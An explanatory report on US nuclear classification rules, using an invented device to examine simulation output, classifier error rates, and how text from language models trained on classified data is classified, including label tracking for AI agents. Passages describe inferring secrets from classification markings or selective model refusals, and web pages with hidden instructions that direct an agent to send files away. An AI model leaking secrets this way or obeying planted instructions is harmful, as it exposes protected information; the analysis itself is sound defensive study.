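An engineer simulates the shutter of the Lantern, the imaginary device from the earlier sections. The overnight run models the shutter as built, then with other springs and oils. By morning it has written 3,000 files, all protected as Secret RD. The engineer wants to use four results in an unclassified presentation to colleagues.

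Topic 3.3 of the guide makes the closing time Secret RD. The guide also has a page on simulations:

| Topic | Information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | The numerical method, and the percentage error in its results | Unclassified |
| 3.5 | The position of the blades as a fraction of full travel, against time as a fraction of the closing time | Unclassified |
| 3.6 | The rate at which the shutter's motor pulses (ten times a second) | Unclassified |
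| 3.7 | The closing time with one trial combination of spring and oil, other than the Lantern's own | Unclassified |
| 3.8 | A set of such closing times complete enough to identify the best combination | Secret RD |

The engineer starts with a convergence plot, which shows whether the percentage error in the closing time shrinks as the simulation uses shorter time steps. Each halving of the step cut the error to a quarter, from 8% to 2% to 0.5%. Topic 3.4 makes this information about the method's accuracy unclassified. But the legend includes the words "4,000 steps of 0.001 seconds". The simulation stops when the shutter closes, so anyone can multiply the two numbers and get a closing time of four seconds. The classifier finds the plot Secret RD as drawn, but unclassified after the engineer removes the legend.

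The normalized curve shows the movement of the blades, and both axes run from 0 to 1. It seems to match topic 3.5 exactly. However, the curve has 40 small ripples, one for each pulse of the motor, and topic 3.6 gives the rate of the pulses:

closing time = 40 pulses ÷ 10 pulses per second = 4 seconds

The presentation does not mention the motor, but the classifier also has to consider unclassified facts that readers could find elsewhere. Two unclassified facts together reveal a classified one, so the plot is Secret RD. This is classification by association. The engineer then draws a smooth line through the ripples, and the classifier finds the new version unclassified.

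The third result is an absolute value, the log line "closed at 4.0 s", which is Secret RD under topic 3.3. Rounding it to "about four seconds" would not change its classification. The engineer can instead state that the shutter closes in under a minute, which the guide allows.

The last is a full parameter sweep, a table of closing times for combinations of 20 springs and 10 oils. Any single row is unclassified under topic 3.7, but the table is Secret RD under topic 3.8 because it shows which combination works best. This is classification by compilation, which the derivative classifier can apply only because the guide has a topic for it. Without that topic, only the Director could classify the table on this basis. The classifier cannot portion-mark a compilation and must add a statement that nobody may use it as a source for other classification decisions.

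Before the review, the engineer had deleted the row for the Lantern's own spring and oil. The other 199 combinations remained, so a reader could identify the Lantern's spring and oil from the missing row and get a good estimate of the Lantern's closing time from the neighboring rows. The table would therefore be Secret RD under topic 3.3 even if topic 3.8 did not exist.

The presentation can include two edited plots and one vague sentence.

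### Why the work is manageable

The classifier in this example had to look at only four results from a run that wrote 3,000 files. Several features of simulation work make this possible.

A code normally writes the same quantities after every run, so analysts can write guide topics for them in advance. A classifier who has reviewed many similar plots also learns where the problems tend to be. New quantities usually appear because a developer has added them on purpose, so there is time to ask for guidance. Sinkula notes that some guide topics require classifiers to protect certain new developments at the highest level and refer them to the Office of Classification.

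The classifier can also find out exactly what was simulated, because someone chose the device, dimensions and conditions and entered them in an input file. If it is unclear whether a curve describes the Lantern or a textbook door, the input file should show which.

The author is usually available to explain the results. A classifier might not recognize the ripples in the normalized curve, but the engineer who built the model would probably know that they came from the motor. This helps less with old archives, whose authors may have retired.

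The most important feature is probably that few items leave the classified system. If the engineer had needed an unclassified copy of every file, familiar fields and the author's help would not have saved much time. At five minutes per file, the classifier would have needed 250 hours to review one night's output.

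## How much can human classifiers review, and how often do they err?

In 2006 the Department of Energy had about 4,600 derivative classifiers, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nearly all of them classified documents alongside their main job, and most were scientists, engineers or other technical staff. The report is old, but it has the most useful public data on how accurately people classify nuclear documents. Most later audits cover only National Security Information (NSI) or other agencies, so they are less direct evidence about Restricted Data.

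### How many decisions classifiers make

The department classified about 58,000 documents in 2005, after a record 62,281 in 2004. Only about a quarter of the 2005 decisions concerned NSI, so most presumably concerned nuclear information. The 2005 total is an average of about 13 documents for each of the 4,600 classifiers, or roughly one a month. If those documents averaged 19 pages, like the ones department inspectors sampled in those years, each classifier handled an average of about 240 pages of newly classified material that year.

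The real workload was larger, because the total does not include documents that classifiers reviewed and found unclassified. GAO did not report how many of those there were. An average also doesn't show how workloads varied between classifiers. A classifier in a busy weapons group may have reviewed several documents a day, while others went months without one.

Counts for the whole government are much larger but less reliable. The Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives that oversees NSI, has collected yearly totals of derivative decisions from agencies. Its *Report to the President 2004* gives 15.3 million for that fiscal year. The total was 77.5 million in fiscal 2014, according to the official announcement reposted by Price (2015) in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. The National Coalition for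 History reported a 32% drop to 52.8 million in fiscal 2015, and the National Archives announced a total of 55.2 million for fiscal 2016.

It seems unlikely that agencies made a third fewer decisions in a single year. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has described the counts as estimates and promised to improve the method behind them. In its report for fiscal 2018, ISOO said that reforming its data collection would take several years. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *National Archives and Records Administration Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that ISOO still had not fully documented its controls over data collection, so its annual figures might be incomplete.

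### Wrong decisions about content

Between 2000 and 2005, the department's Office of Classification carried out 34 inspections at laboratories, factories and field offices. Its inspectors reviewed 12,170 documents with 225,650 pages and found 20 misclassified documents, or 0.16%. They counted an error if a document had the wrong level or category, or if an unclassified document contained classified information. They found no errors at 25 of the 34 sites.

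GAO published the results for each inspection, and the errors are not spread evenly:

| Site | Documents reviewed | Misclassified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 449 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Livermore National Laboratory | 222 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Sandia National Laboratories (two sites) | 361 | 2 | 0.6% |
| All other inspections | 11,138 | 10 | 0.09% |

The three weapons laboratories had half of the errors but less than a tenth of the documents. Their combined error rate was about 1%, roughly ten times the rate elsewhere, possibly because laboratories write more new technical documents, which are harder to classify than administrative records. The 1% rate is probably a better starting point than the overall rate of 0.16% for judging how well classifiers handle weapons data.

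Most of the 20 documents were already classified, but at the wrong level or in the wrong category. GAO was more concerned about several that should have been classified and were not. At Los Alamos, inspectors checked 135 new unclassified documents and found one in the technical library that contained classified nuclear weapons information. At Sandia's New Mexico site, they checked just over 170 unclassified documents and found two that contained classified information. That is about 1% of the unclassified documents checked at the two sites. GAO chose to describe these inspections because they turned up serious errors, so the rate across all laboratories could well be lower.

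The Los Alamos sample also illustrates recall, the share of classified documents that reviewers catch. The inspectors looked at 314 documents marked as classified and found one other that should have been, so the laboratory's reviewers had caught 314 out of 315, or 99.7%. But recall depends on how many unclassified documents a laboratory writes. Suppose it writes ten for every classified one, and one in 135 of those ten-to-one unclassified documents contains a missed secret. For every 1,000 documents correctly marked as classified, about 74 of the 10,000 marked as unclassified would then contain secrets. Recall would fall to 93%, even though the reviewers were just as careful. One error is far too few to estimate a real rate, but at any given error rate, recall falls as the share of unclassified documents grows.

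The 2000–2005 figures warrant caution. The inspectors could not take random samples because the department has no complete inventory of its classified documents. At Los Alamos they could enter any vault and choose what they wanted, but at a service center in Albuquerque they chose from documents that local officials had selected. Free choice might raise the measured error rate, since inspectors may ask for the most difficult documents, while preselection might lower it. GAO did not check any classified documents itself because it lacked the technical expertise.

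The only later figures on content errors at the department are for NSI. In the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department’s Classification of National Security Information* (2017), inspectors sorted errors into three grades that the Office of Classification had defined:

- Critical errors may expose a document to people without the right clearance. The main example is under-classification.
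- Major errors are substantial mistakes in how a document is protected, such as over-classification.
- Marking errors are formal mistakes that do not substantially affect protection.

The inspectors examined 232 documents and emails. None had a critical error, and 17 (7%) had a major one. The major errors included both over-classification and incorrect declassification instructions, so fewer than 7% of the documents were over-classified. The inspectors selected the sample by judgment and did not assess any RD. Even with a random sample of this size, finding no critical errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

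An engineer who cannot share a harmless plot because it was over-classified has a reason to complain, but according to GAO, documents wrongly left unclassified are unlikely to be discovered without systematic oversight. The department stopped its own inspections for about four months after October 2005, when it moved them to an office that mainly inspected physical security.

### Wrong markings

Marking errors are far more common than wrong decisions about content. In the 2017 review, 153 of the 232 documents and emails had only marking errors, typically missing portion marks or incomplete details about the classifier's organization. Only 62 had no errors.

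The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General attributed the errors partly to inattention and weak reinforcement by managers. Some classifiers also classified documents too rarely to stay in practice, which is plausible if the average was about one a month. At one site, many of the errors came from a template based on an incorrect example in the department's marking guide, so a single repeated mistake can account for much of an error rate.

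In an earlier review, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2014) found a system that automatically marked emails as Secret RD, whatever they contained. Officials confirmed that this could over-classify NSI, but the inspectors found no case where it had. This resembles marking simulation output at system high, except that a reader may think someone deliberately chose an email's label.

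Other agencies have similar trouble with markings. In *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2013), the department's inspector general found 357 marking errors in a sample of 141 documents, about two and a half per document. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, called the audit useful but thought it concentrated too much on administrative issues like proper marking, according to Courthouse News. The CIA reported in its *FY 2015 Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data Report* (2015) that it had reviewed 2,614 documents and that portion marking was still a serious weakness.

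A council of federal inspectors general compared reviews at 13 agencies (CIGIE 2019). All 13 inspectors general reported discrepancies in derivative classification in 2013, and 11 did in 2016. These are counts of agencies with at least one discrepancy, so they don't show what share of documents had errors.

Occasionally someone without the proper authority makes a classification decision, which breaks the rules even if the classification is correct. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) concerns a person at Los Alamos who signed a document as a derivative classifier without that authority.

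### Nuclear secrets in released records

The largest document reviews took place at the National Archives. Executive Order 12958, issued in 1995, automatically declassified most historical NSI records at 25 years unless an agency obtained an exemption. RD and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) cannot be declassified this way, but other agencies declassified files that contained some of this information. Congress responded with the Kyl and Lott amendments to the defense authorization acts for fiscal 1999 and 2000. The amendments require the Department of Energy to report any RD or FRD it finds in such records.

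The department began re-examining released records in 1999 and had almost finished by September 2006, according to Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*. Its reports to Congress give the number of pages examined and the number found to contain RD or FRD. The last column here converts the results to a common scale:

| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Documents with RD or FRD | Pages with RD or FRD | Such pages per million |
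|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 4th | 28 million | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Department of Energy, 12th | 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 450 |
| Department of Energy, 13th | 1.27 million | 109 | 175 | 140 |
| Department of Energy, 21st (microfilm) | 2.59 million | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Department of Energy, 22nd | 0.47 million | 116 | 736 | 1,580 |
| Department of Energy, 25th | 4.03 million | 515 | 1,193 | 300 |

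The rates vary by a factor of more than 700, so an average would mean little. The rates probably depend mostly on which collections the reviewers examined. A box of files on overseas bases is much more likely to contain nuclear information than a box of trade correspondence.

Many of the discoveries were FRD, including 854 of the 1,193 pages in the 25th report. In the 19th report, the most common type was the location of old weapons storage depots (Aftergood, 2006, *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info*). The releases also included some information related to weapon design.

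We can learn little from these errors about derivative classifiers at the weapons laboratories. The records in the reports belonged mainly to agencies such as the State and Defense Departments, whose reviewers were deciding what to release and may have known little about nuclear weapons. The results are better evidence of what happens when people review nuclear information outside their expertise. As further evidence, the Department of Energy told Congress in an early letter that its staff at the Archives had stopped the release of about 2,250 more documents, some 22,500 pages, that other agencies had improperly declassified.

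The totals are also minimums. They include only what the department's reviewers noticed, and the reports do not estimate how much those reviewers missed.

### Speed and agreement between reviewers

No one seems to have published a figure for how many pages a derivative classifier can review in a day, and neither GAO nor the Energy Department's inspector general reported one. The five minutes per file in the Lantern example is therefore an assumption.

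The large page counts do not show how much a reviewer can read closely. By December 1999, the Department of Energy (1999) had audited about 52 million pages at the Archives. It had assigned 15 reviewers there in January 1999 and later increased the number to 44. If all 44 had worked the entire year, each would have covered about 4,700 pages per working day, or one every six seconds. They must have skimmed or sampled much of the material, unless they had a lot of help.

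The inspections at the department's own sites imply a slower pace. Teams of three to ten people spent two to five days at a site. At Los Alamos they covered 16,454 pages, which would be about 330 pages per person per day for a team of ten working five days. The teams also checked training, guides and management, and they may have reviewed some documents before they arrived. They were looking for mistakes in finished documents. A classifier who has to compare every statement in a new document with the guides, and ask the author what a column of numbers means, would surely be slower.

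It is also unclear how often two trained classifiers agree. The department could measure this by having two classifiers review the same documents independently and comparing their answers. GAO and the inspector general did not run such a test, but department officials told GAO that classification decisions involve some subjectivity.

The closest evidence comes from a 2004 inspection of a factory in Kansas City. Inspectors reviewed 29 documents and concluded that two were misclassified, but the plant appealed and the Office of Classification upheld the original decisions. Across all 34 inspections, inspectors therefore made at least 22 findings of misclassification and had to withdraw at least two. Inspectors are sometimes wrong, so their disagreement doesn't conclusively prove that the original decision was wrong.

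A high rate of agreement could also be misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 documents are easy, because they plainly match one guide topic, and two classifiers agree on all of them. If they disagree on three of the five hard ones, they still agree on 97% of the total. A useful study should therefore report agreement on the hard documents separately. The department may already have some suitable data, since declassifying a document takes two reviewers, but only if it recorded the first reviewer's opinion before the second could change it.

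### How many classifiers there are now

There seems to be no current public count of derivative classifiers at the weapons laboratories. The 4,600 in 2006 worked across the whole department, but the 534 in the department's 2022 report worked only at headquarters, so the two numbers do not show whether the workforce has grown or shrunk.

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that NNSA had 1,991 federal employees at the peak early in fiscal 2025 and had lost 236 of them, or 11.9%, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. Most retired or resigned, and NNSA hired very few replacements. The losses affected occupations that the agency considers critical to its mission, including nuclear engineers.

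GAO's summary does not give a separate figure for classifiers. The cuts may have had little direct effect on document review at the laboratories, where contractors employ most of the staff. The figure of 236 excludes NNSA's roughly 70,000 contractor personnel. Federal headquarters is more exposed to the cuts, since almost half of its classifiers worked for NNSA in 2022. NNSA must also agree to classification guides for its own programs, so a shortage of experienced federal staff could delay new guidance even if every laboratory kept all its classifiers.

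Demand for review is probably rising at the same time. According to GAO, NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, including a $200 billion program to modernize nuclear weapons and the facilities that support them.

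## Is a model's text classified by where it came from or by what it says?

Imagine that a weapons laboratory trains a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, on its reports about the Lantern, the invented device from the earlier sections. Some of the reports contain Restricted Data (RD), so this is a weapons-trained model. An engineer asks it to describe the device, and it produces this paragraph:

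The Lantern has a nine-blade shutter that closes in six seconds. The Lantern's collar has a mass of three kilograms.

The engineer wants to paste the paragraph into an unclassified email. Whether that is allowed could depend on the paragraph's origin or its content. Classification by origin gives a text the level of the model, system or data it came from, so everything this model wrote would be Secret RD, even a soup recipe. Classification by content gives a text only the level that its statements require under the classification guides, so the soup recipe would be unclassified. The federal rules use both approaches, but at different times.

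### Origin before review, content at review

Under the eCFR text of Part 1045, anything that may contain RD is a working paper until a derivative classifier reviews it. A model trained on Secret reports might repeat them in any answer about the Lantern. Because the engineer's paragraph came from such a model, it starts as a Secret RD working paper.

It is less clear whether the soup recipe needs a review. Part 1045 does not define "potentially", and the Department of Energy's order requires a review only in classified subject areas, which do not include soup. But a laboratory that marks everything from a classified system at the system's highest level would protect the recipe anyway.

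The engineer's own opinion of the paragraph does not matter at this stage. The older version of the regulation required a review only when people believed they had information that might be RD. The Department of Energy's 2018 notice dropped that condition because such a belief "may be unreliable". Dropping it seems even more important for generated text, because people who write a report usually know where their numbers came from, but someone reading a model's answer may not realize that one of the numbers is secret.

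At the review, the classifier compares the statements in the paragraph with the guide. Nothing in Part 1045's instructions for derivative classification makes a statement RD because a particular machine produced it. If every statement is unclassified under the guide, the paragraph is unclassified too, unless the statements reveal something more in combination.

A classifier can also rely on a source document, an existing portion-marked document whose classified information someone has "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form". This describes fairly well what a model does with its training data. But the classifier would have to identify the source document on the front page, and normally nobody can tell which of thousands of reports a generated sentence came from, so in practice the classifier needs a guide.

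A model and a paragraph it generates are separate pieces of matter, so finding the paragraph unclassified does not change the status of the file that stores the model. Classified matter is anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. A weapons-trained model can reveal RD to someone who asks the right question, so its file is presumably classified, even though it looks like a list of meaningless numbers.

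### True statements, recalled or inferred

The model arrived at its four sentences in different ways:

| Statement | How the model produced it | Accuracy | Result under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lantern has a shutter | Recalled from many documents | True | Unclassified |
| The shutter has nine blades | Recalled from a classified report | True | Confidential RD |
| The shutter closes in six seconds | Guessed | False; it takes four seconds | Unclear |
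| The collar has a mass of three kilograms | Inferred from public sources | True | Secret RD |

The number of blades is the simplest case. The guide classifies it as Confidential RD whether the model copied the report word for word or paraphrased it.

No report in the training data gave the mass of the collar. The model calculated it from a newspaper photograph of the collar next to a ruler and a handbook value for the density of steel. The result is still Secret RD, because the guide topic covers the mass itself, not just documents that mention it. For the same reason, facts that an author copies from public sources also need review.

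A derivative classifier therefore does not need to know whether a model recalled a fact or inferred it, which is often impossible to determine.

The difference matters more if no guide topic covers the fact and the question goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. One of the Director's criteria is whether the information is widely known or "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". If a model can infer a fact from public sources, people probably can too, which is a reason not to classify it. But an inference by a weapons-trained model is weak evidence of this, because even if the model cites only a photograph and a handbook, its classified training data may have influenced which photograph it used and which of several possible answers it gave. It would be better to test this with a model that has no classified training.

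The paragraph is Secret RD because of the collar, whatever the status of the other sentences. The engineer might delete the sentences about the blades and the collar and keep the rest. Under the eCFR's general rule for National Security Information (NSI), each portion's marking reflects its own content, not that of its neighbors. By the same logic, the sentence about the shutter's existence remains unclassified, and the shortened paragraph's classification depends entirely on the false closing time.

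### Can a false statement be Restricted Data?

Part 1045 does not explain whether "all data concerning" nuclear weapons includes false statements, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The case against classifying a false statement starts with Part 1045's definition of information as "facts, data, or knowledge". A wrong closing time is neither a fact nor knowledge. The guide topic covers "the time the shutter takes to close", and six seconds is not that time. Releasing the wrong time also seems unlikely to cause the "undue risk" that justifies classification, because an adversary who believed it would be worse off.

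Incorrect data can still be classified, because the Atomic Energy Act covers theoretical analysis and does not require it to be correct. A laboratory's records include many early estimates, abandoned dimensions and mistaken calculations. If every incorrect number were unclassified, a large part of a weapon's design history would be too.

False answers also vary in how far they are from the truth. "4.2 seconds" is false, but it would be almost as useful to an adversary as the true figure. Even "six seconds" would help a reader who previously knew only that the shutter closes in under a minute. An answer as far off as "six centuries" would reveal nothing.

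The Lantern's guide classifies the closing time as Secret but does not state it, so a classifier who doesn't know the time cannot tell from the guide that six seconds is wrong. They would have to look up the true value or ask someone on the shutter team, which would slow the review and spread the secret to more people.

The most workable approach is probably to treat a specific and plausible statement on a classified topic as if it were true. However, a model can produce any number of wrong answers, and the laboratory would have to protect them all. The approach may also conflict with Part 1045, which forbids using classification to withhold information that does not require protection. An official who classified a wrong number would need to explain what harm its release could do.

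Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's temporary group on generative AI. At a public event in February 2024, someone asked Lugo about models that reveal classified information by combining unclassified data. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, Lugo doubted whether people could trust that a model's output was classified, or "if it's real or not". Lugo did not explain how a reviewer should treat output that turned out to be false.

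### How a marking can confirm a secret

Releasing a false statement can do harm if reviewers withhold the true ones. Under the Lantern's guide, anyone may know that the shutter closes in under a minute. Suppose an outsider has a public chatbot write 59 sentences, one for each whole number of seconds from 1 to 59, and submits them all for review. If the reviewers cleared the 58 false sentences and marked the true one Secret RD, the outsider would learn the closing time.

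Statements about ranges would work even faster. The outsider could start with "the shutter takes more than 30 seconds" and choose each new statement based on the last result. Six decisions would be enough, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities.

Marking a statement as classified gives readers a good reason to believe it, which the statement alone does not provide. A chatbot's claim that the shutter has nine blades is only a guess until an official stamps it Confidential RD.

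Section 1045.65 of the regulation, often called the "no comment" rule, is meant to prevent this kind of confirmation. People with access to RD must not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of published information that is RD or that they suspect is RD. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) explains the rule in more detail. The bulletin predates the current regulation but is still listed on the department's policy page, *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports*.

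The bulletin defines a comment as any activity that would let a person without authorized access locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Employees may read and keep an unmarked article that contains classified information, but they must not write on it that a certain paragraph is correct. If someone does, a derivative classifier has to review the annotated copy, which may be classified even though the article is publicly available.

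A model trained on weapons data could produce the same kind of annotation. If a user pastes in a magazine article and asks whether it is accurate, the reply "only the third paragraph is right" contains no design data, but it would confirm whatever is in that paragraph. A classifier would therefore have to read the reply together with the article.

Refusals can also reveal information. The department warns that selective use of "no comment" may confirm a secret. It suggests that employees respond to any question in a classified subject area with "We do not comment on this type of information". Similarly, a model that people without clearances can use would refuse every question on a classified subject. If it denied that the shutter had eight or ten blades but refused to discuss nine, it would reveal the answer. The same reasoning supports marking false closing times the same way as true ones.

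Another provision of the bulletin could affect AI developers. Employees may collect open publications on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but they must not limit the collection to publications that contain classified information. If a laboratory wanted to help a company remove sensitive web pages from its training data, a list of only the pages that contain RD would reveal where to find the classified information. A list of every page on the subject would reveal much less, but removing all those pages would also remove a lot of harmless science.

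The "no comment" rule applies only to people with access to RD and only to information in the open literature, so it covers neither a model nor text that stays on a classified system. If a classifier marks the engineer's paragraph Secret RD and the paragraph stays on that system, nobody without a clearance learns anything from the marking.

Even so, some readers with clearances may not need to know how many blades the shutter has. Portion marks would show them which of the model's sentences a classifier took seriously. Since portion marking is optional for RD, a laboratory could mark only the paragraph as a whole, but readers would then find it harder to tell which parts they could safely repeat.

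### Text from a private model

Now suppose a hobbyist asks a commercial chatbot about the Lantern. The company that built the chatbot had no access to classified data, but the chatbot correctly answers that the shutter has nine blades.

Section 1045.90 of the regulation covers information that private parties generate and that the government does not own, produce or control. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify this information as RD. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then notify the public in the *Federal Register*. The notice does not have to give any details, and it must protect both national security and the private party's interests.

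This is much harder than marking a laboratory's document, which one derivative classifier can do alone. A classifier could not make the hobbyist's text RD by stamping it. Section 1045.90 suggests that private text does not become RD under the regulation until one of the two officials acts, even though Part 1045 on its face applies to any person who generates information with the potential to be RD, which could include the hobbyist.

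Whether text is private depends on the work it was written for as well as the model that wrote it. The regulation defines government information to include information "produced by or for" the government. A laboratory engineer who uses a commercial chatbot to write a report is probably producing government information, so the ordinary review rules would apply.

For a private model, it again matters whether the model recalled a fact or inferred it. If the number of blades reached the chatbot's training data through a leaked government report, it was RD before the leak and still is. If the chatbot worked out the number from public sources, the information appears to be privately generated, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could decide to classify it. The chatbot's sentence is the same in both cases, and the company may be unable to tell which applies. The regulation does not address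 a private party's independent discovery of a fact that the government has already classified.

The procedure could work for a single invention, such as a company's new method of enriching uranium. It is a poor fit for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, unless one decision could cover a whole class of answers. Even a notice without details would reveal that a private party had recently produced something sensitive.

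The government has recently taken a less formal approach to AI work in cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Section 1045.90 could not apply because codebreaking falls outside the definition of RD. The administration was also trying to delay the production of new information, whereas section 1045.90 restricts information that somebody has already produced.

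### Making labels follow the data

A laboratory might save its classifiers some work if software could show that a paragraph drew only on unclassified sources. The general method is information-flow control, in which software attaches a label to each piece of data and calculates a label for anything that a program makes from it.

The easiest case is a model that has learned nothing secret but can look up documents while it answers. The output takes the highest label of its inputs:

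label of output = highest of (question, document 1, document 2, ...)

If the model retrieves an unclassified manual and a Confidential RD report, its answer is Confidential RD, even if the answer quotes only the manual. This is also classification by origin, but applied to each answer rather than to the whole system.

A clearance alone is not enough to read nuclear information, because the reader must also have a reason to know it. *APPA* (2026), a design for AI agents (models that can use tools such as search and email), labels each piece of data with a list of its authorized readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one report and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a cautious system would let only Ben and Cara read an answer that used both.

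Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to messages, to the results of searches and other tools, and even to individual fields within a result. The system in *SPA* (2026) also considers the data that led an agent to take a step. For example, if an agent runs a web search because of something in a Secret report, the results take on the report's label, since the choice of search could reveal the secret. Before showing results to a user, the system checks each item separately and removes only those the user is not allowed to see.

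When an ordinary program adds two columns of a table, software can trace which cells contributed to the total. But when a language model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, no reliable method shows which documents influenced which words. Costa and colleagues therefore pass labels on conservatively, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as "an open problem".

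As a result, labels tend to rise. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps a running label that covers all the data an agent has processed. If an engineer asks the agent about a Secret report and then about the cafeteria menu, the system labels the answer about the menu Secret too.

Suppose a session takes the highest classification of any document the model reads during it. If 2% of the documents in an archive are Secret and the model retrieves 20 at random for each answer, the chance that the first answer makes the session Secret is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. After ten answers, the model has read 200 documents and the chance is about 98%. If staff then save the answers in the archive, the share of Secret documents rises and later sessions become Secret sooner. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion". Eventually every piece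 of data has every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to share.

Researchers have suggested a few ways to slow the rise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries from each source. This could work for some commercial secrets, but it does not suit RD very well. Classification guides have no topic for text that is 3% Secret, and a secret can be as short as one word, like "nine" in the engineer's second sentence.

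Another method uses two models: an isolated model reads the restricted documents and stores its answer, and the main model handles that answer without seeing its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a way to keep the main model's label from becoming too restrictive. The method is useful when the main model only has to deliver something, such as a summary of a Secret report for a colleague with the right clearance. It does not help an engineer who wants to paste the summary into an unclassified email, because the summary keeps its Secret label.

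Much of this research has a purpose other than classification, often defending against malicious text, such as a web page with hidden instructions for an agent to send somebody's files to a stranger. A method that prevents such attacks may not identify which sentences in an answer are secret.

### Why training mixes the labels

The systems above track what a model reads while answering, but a model trained on weapons data has also learned from classified data beforehand. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, military models could previously read classified data but not learn from it, and the new plan would embed the data in the models.

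A model stores what it has learned in its weights, which can number in the billions. At each training step, the model tries to predict some text, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After n steps, the final value of each weight is:

final weight = starting weight + change 1 + change 2 + ... + change n

If one of a model's weights ends up at 0.37, that number does not show how much of it came from a Secret report and how much from a cookbook. A laboratory also cannot simply subtract the changes that the report caused. Each change depends on the weights' values at the time, so every later step would have been different without the report.

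If a model is trained on a million unclassified documents and one Secret report, no part of the weights corresponds to the report, so no part can be labeled separately. The cautious choice is to give all the weights the highest label of anything in the training data, which would make the whole model Secret.

The model uses its weights to produce every word, so they count as an input to every answer:

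label of output = highest of (weights, question, documents)

If a model's weights are Secret RD, automatic label tracking gives every answer at least that label, even a soup recipe. For a weapons-trained model, tracking therefore gives the same result as classification by origin. It can show that an answer might contain RD, which the laboratory already knew, but it cannot show that an answer is harmless, so someone has to review the content.

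One response is to train a separate model for each group of people with the same access. If a model learned only from unclassified documents and Confidential RD, its sources would never require a label above Confidential RD, but it could still produce something more sensitive by inference.

Separate models would also limit the spread of information inside the government. If the whole Defense Department shared one model trained on classified data, staff could receive information they aren't authorized to see. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* attributes this concern to Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI.

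But the number of groups can become very large. If ten weapons programs each have their own list of authorized people, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of access to at least one program. A laboratory could train just ten models, one for each program, but none would be much use for a question about two programs.

The alternative is to keep secrets out of the weights and let the model look them up in labeled documents. A session that used only unclassified documents would then be labeled unclassified, and the laboratory could delete or relabel a document without retraining anything. But a model may understand weapons reports less well if it has never been trained on similar ones.

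### What happened to the Pentagon's guide

In February 2024, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima was working on a classification guide for large language models. Lugo said the guide was one of the task force's deliverables and had to be finished before the group could claim "mission complete". The task force was also helping a team from several agencies develop guidelines for the rest of the government.

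The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024, as its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) confirms in *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. CDAO's public summary of the work, *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), recommends further research on classification problems with generative AI, including "classification by aggregation", the problem the audience member had raised with Lugo in February. The summary does not mention a completed guide.

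Radha Plumb, who then headed the office, told reporters that pilot projects would explore how to combine commercial AI with classified data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* quotes Plumb at length on the plans but does not mention the guide either. The guide does not appear to be public, though it may exist inside the government.

Later guidance deals mainly with computer systems and the data people put into them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) "does not delve into classification differences", apart from referring users of certain intelligence information to existing policies. It tells AI teams to talk to classification authorities and data owners about the risks of combining data.

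The guide also recommends that teams regularly evaluate the information their systems produce, at least at each reauthorization. If the outputs are more sensitive than expected, officials can put the system in a different security category. This uses content to correct a judgment based on origin. A laboratory could similarly sample a model's answers, but the sample would not determine the classification of any answer outside it.

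ISOO (2026), the NSI oversight office, published the most recent government-wide guidance in a notice on March 30. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments not approved for it. It also advises agencies to involve their classification staff when deciding what to allow on an AI system.

The notice defines generative AI as a system that produces "new, original content", but it does not explain how to classify that content. Its authority comes from executive orders, not the Atomic Energy Act, so it would not determine how to treat Restricted Data even if it included a rule on outputs.

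## Can unclassified statements add up to a classified answer?

A text can reveal a secret even if every sentence in it is unclassified, because readers can put the sentences together. The rules on association and compilation in Part 1045 cover this. A classifier can apply both rules to a report by reading all of it. But a user of a language model can collect the pieces over several weeks without any single answer containing the combination.

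### Association and compilation

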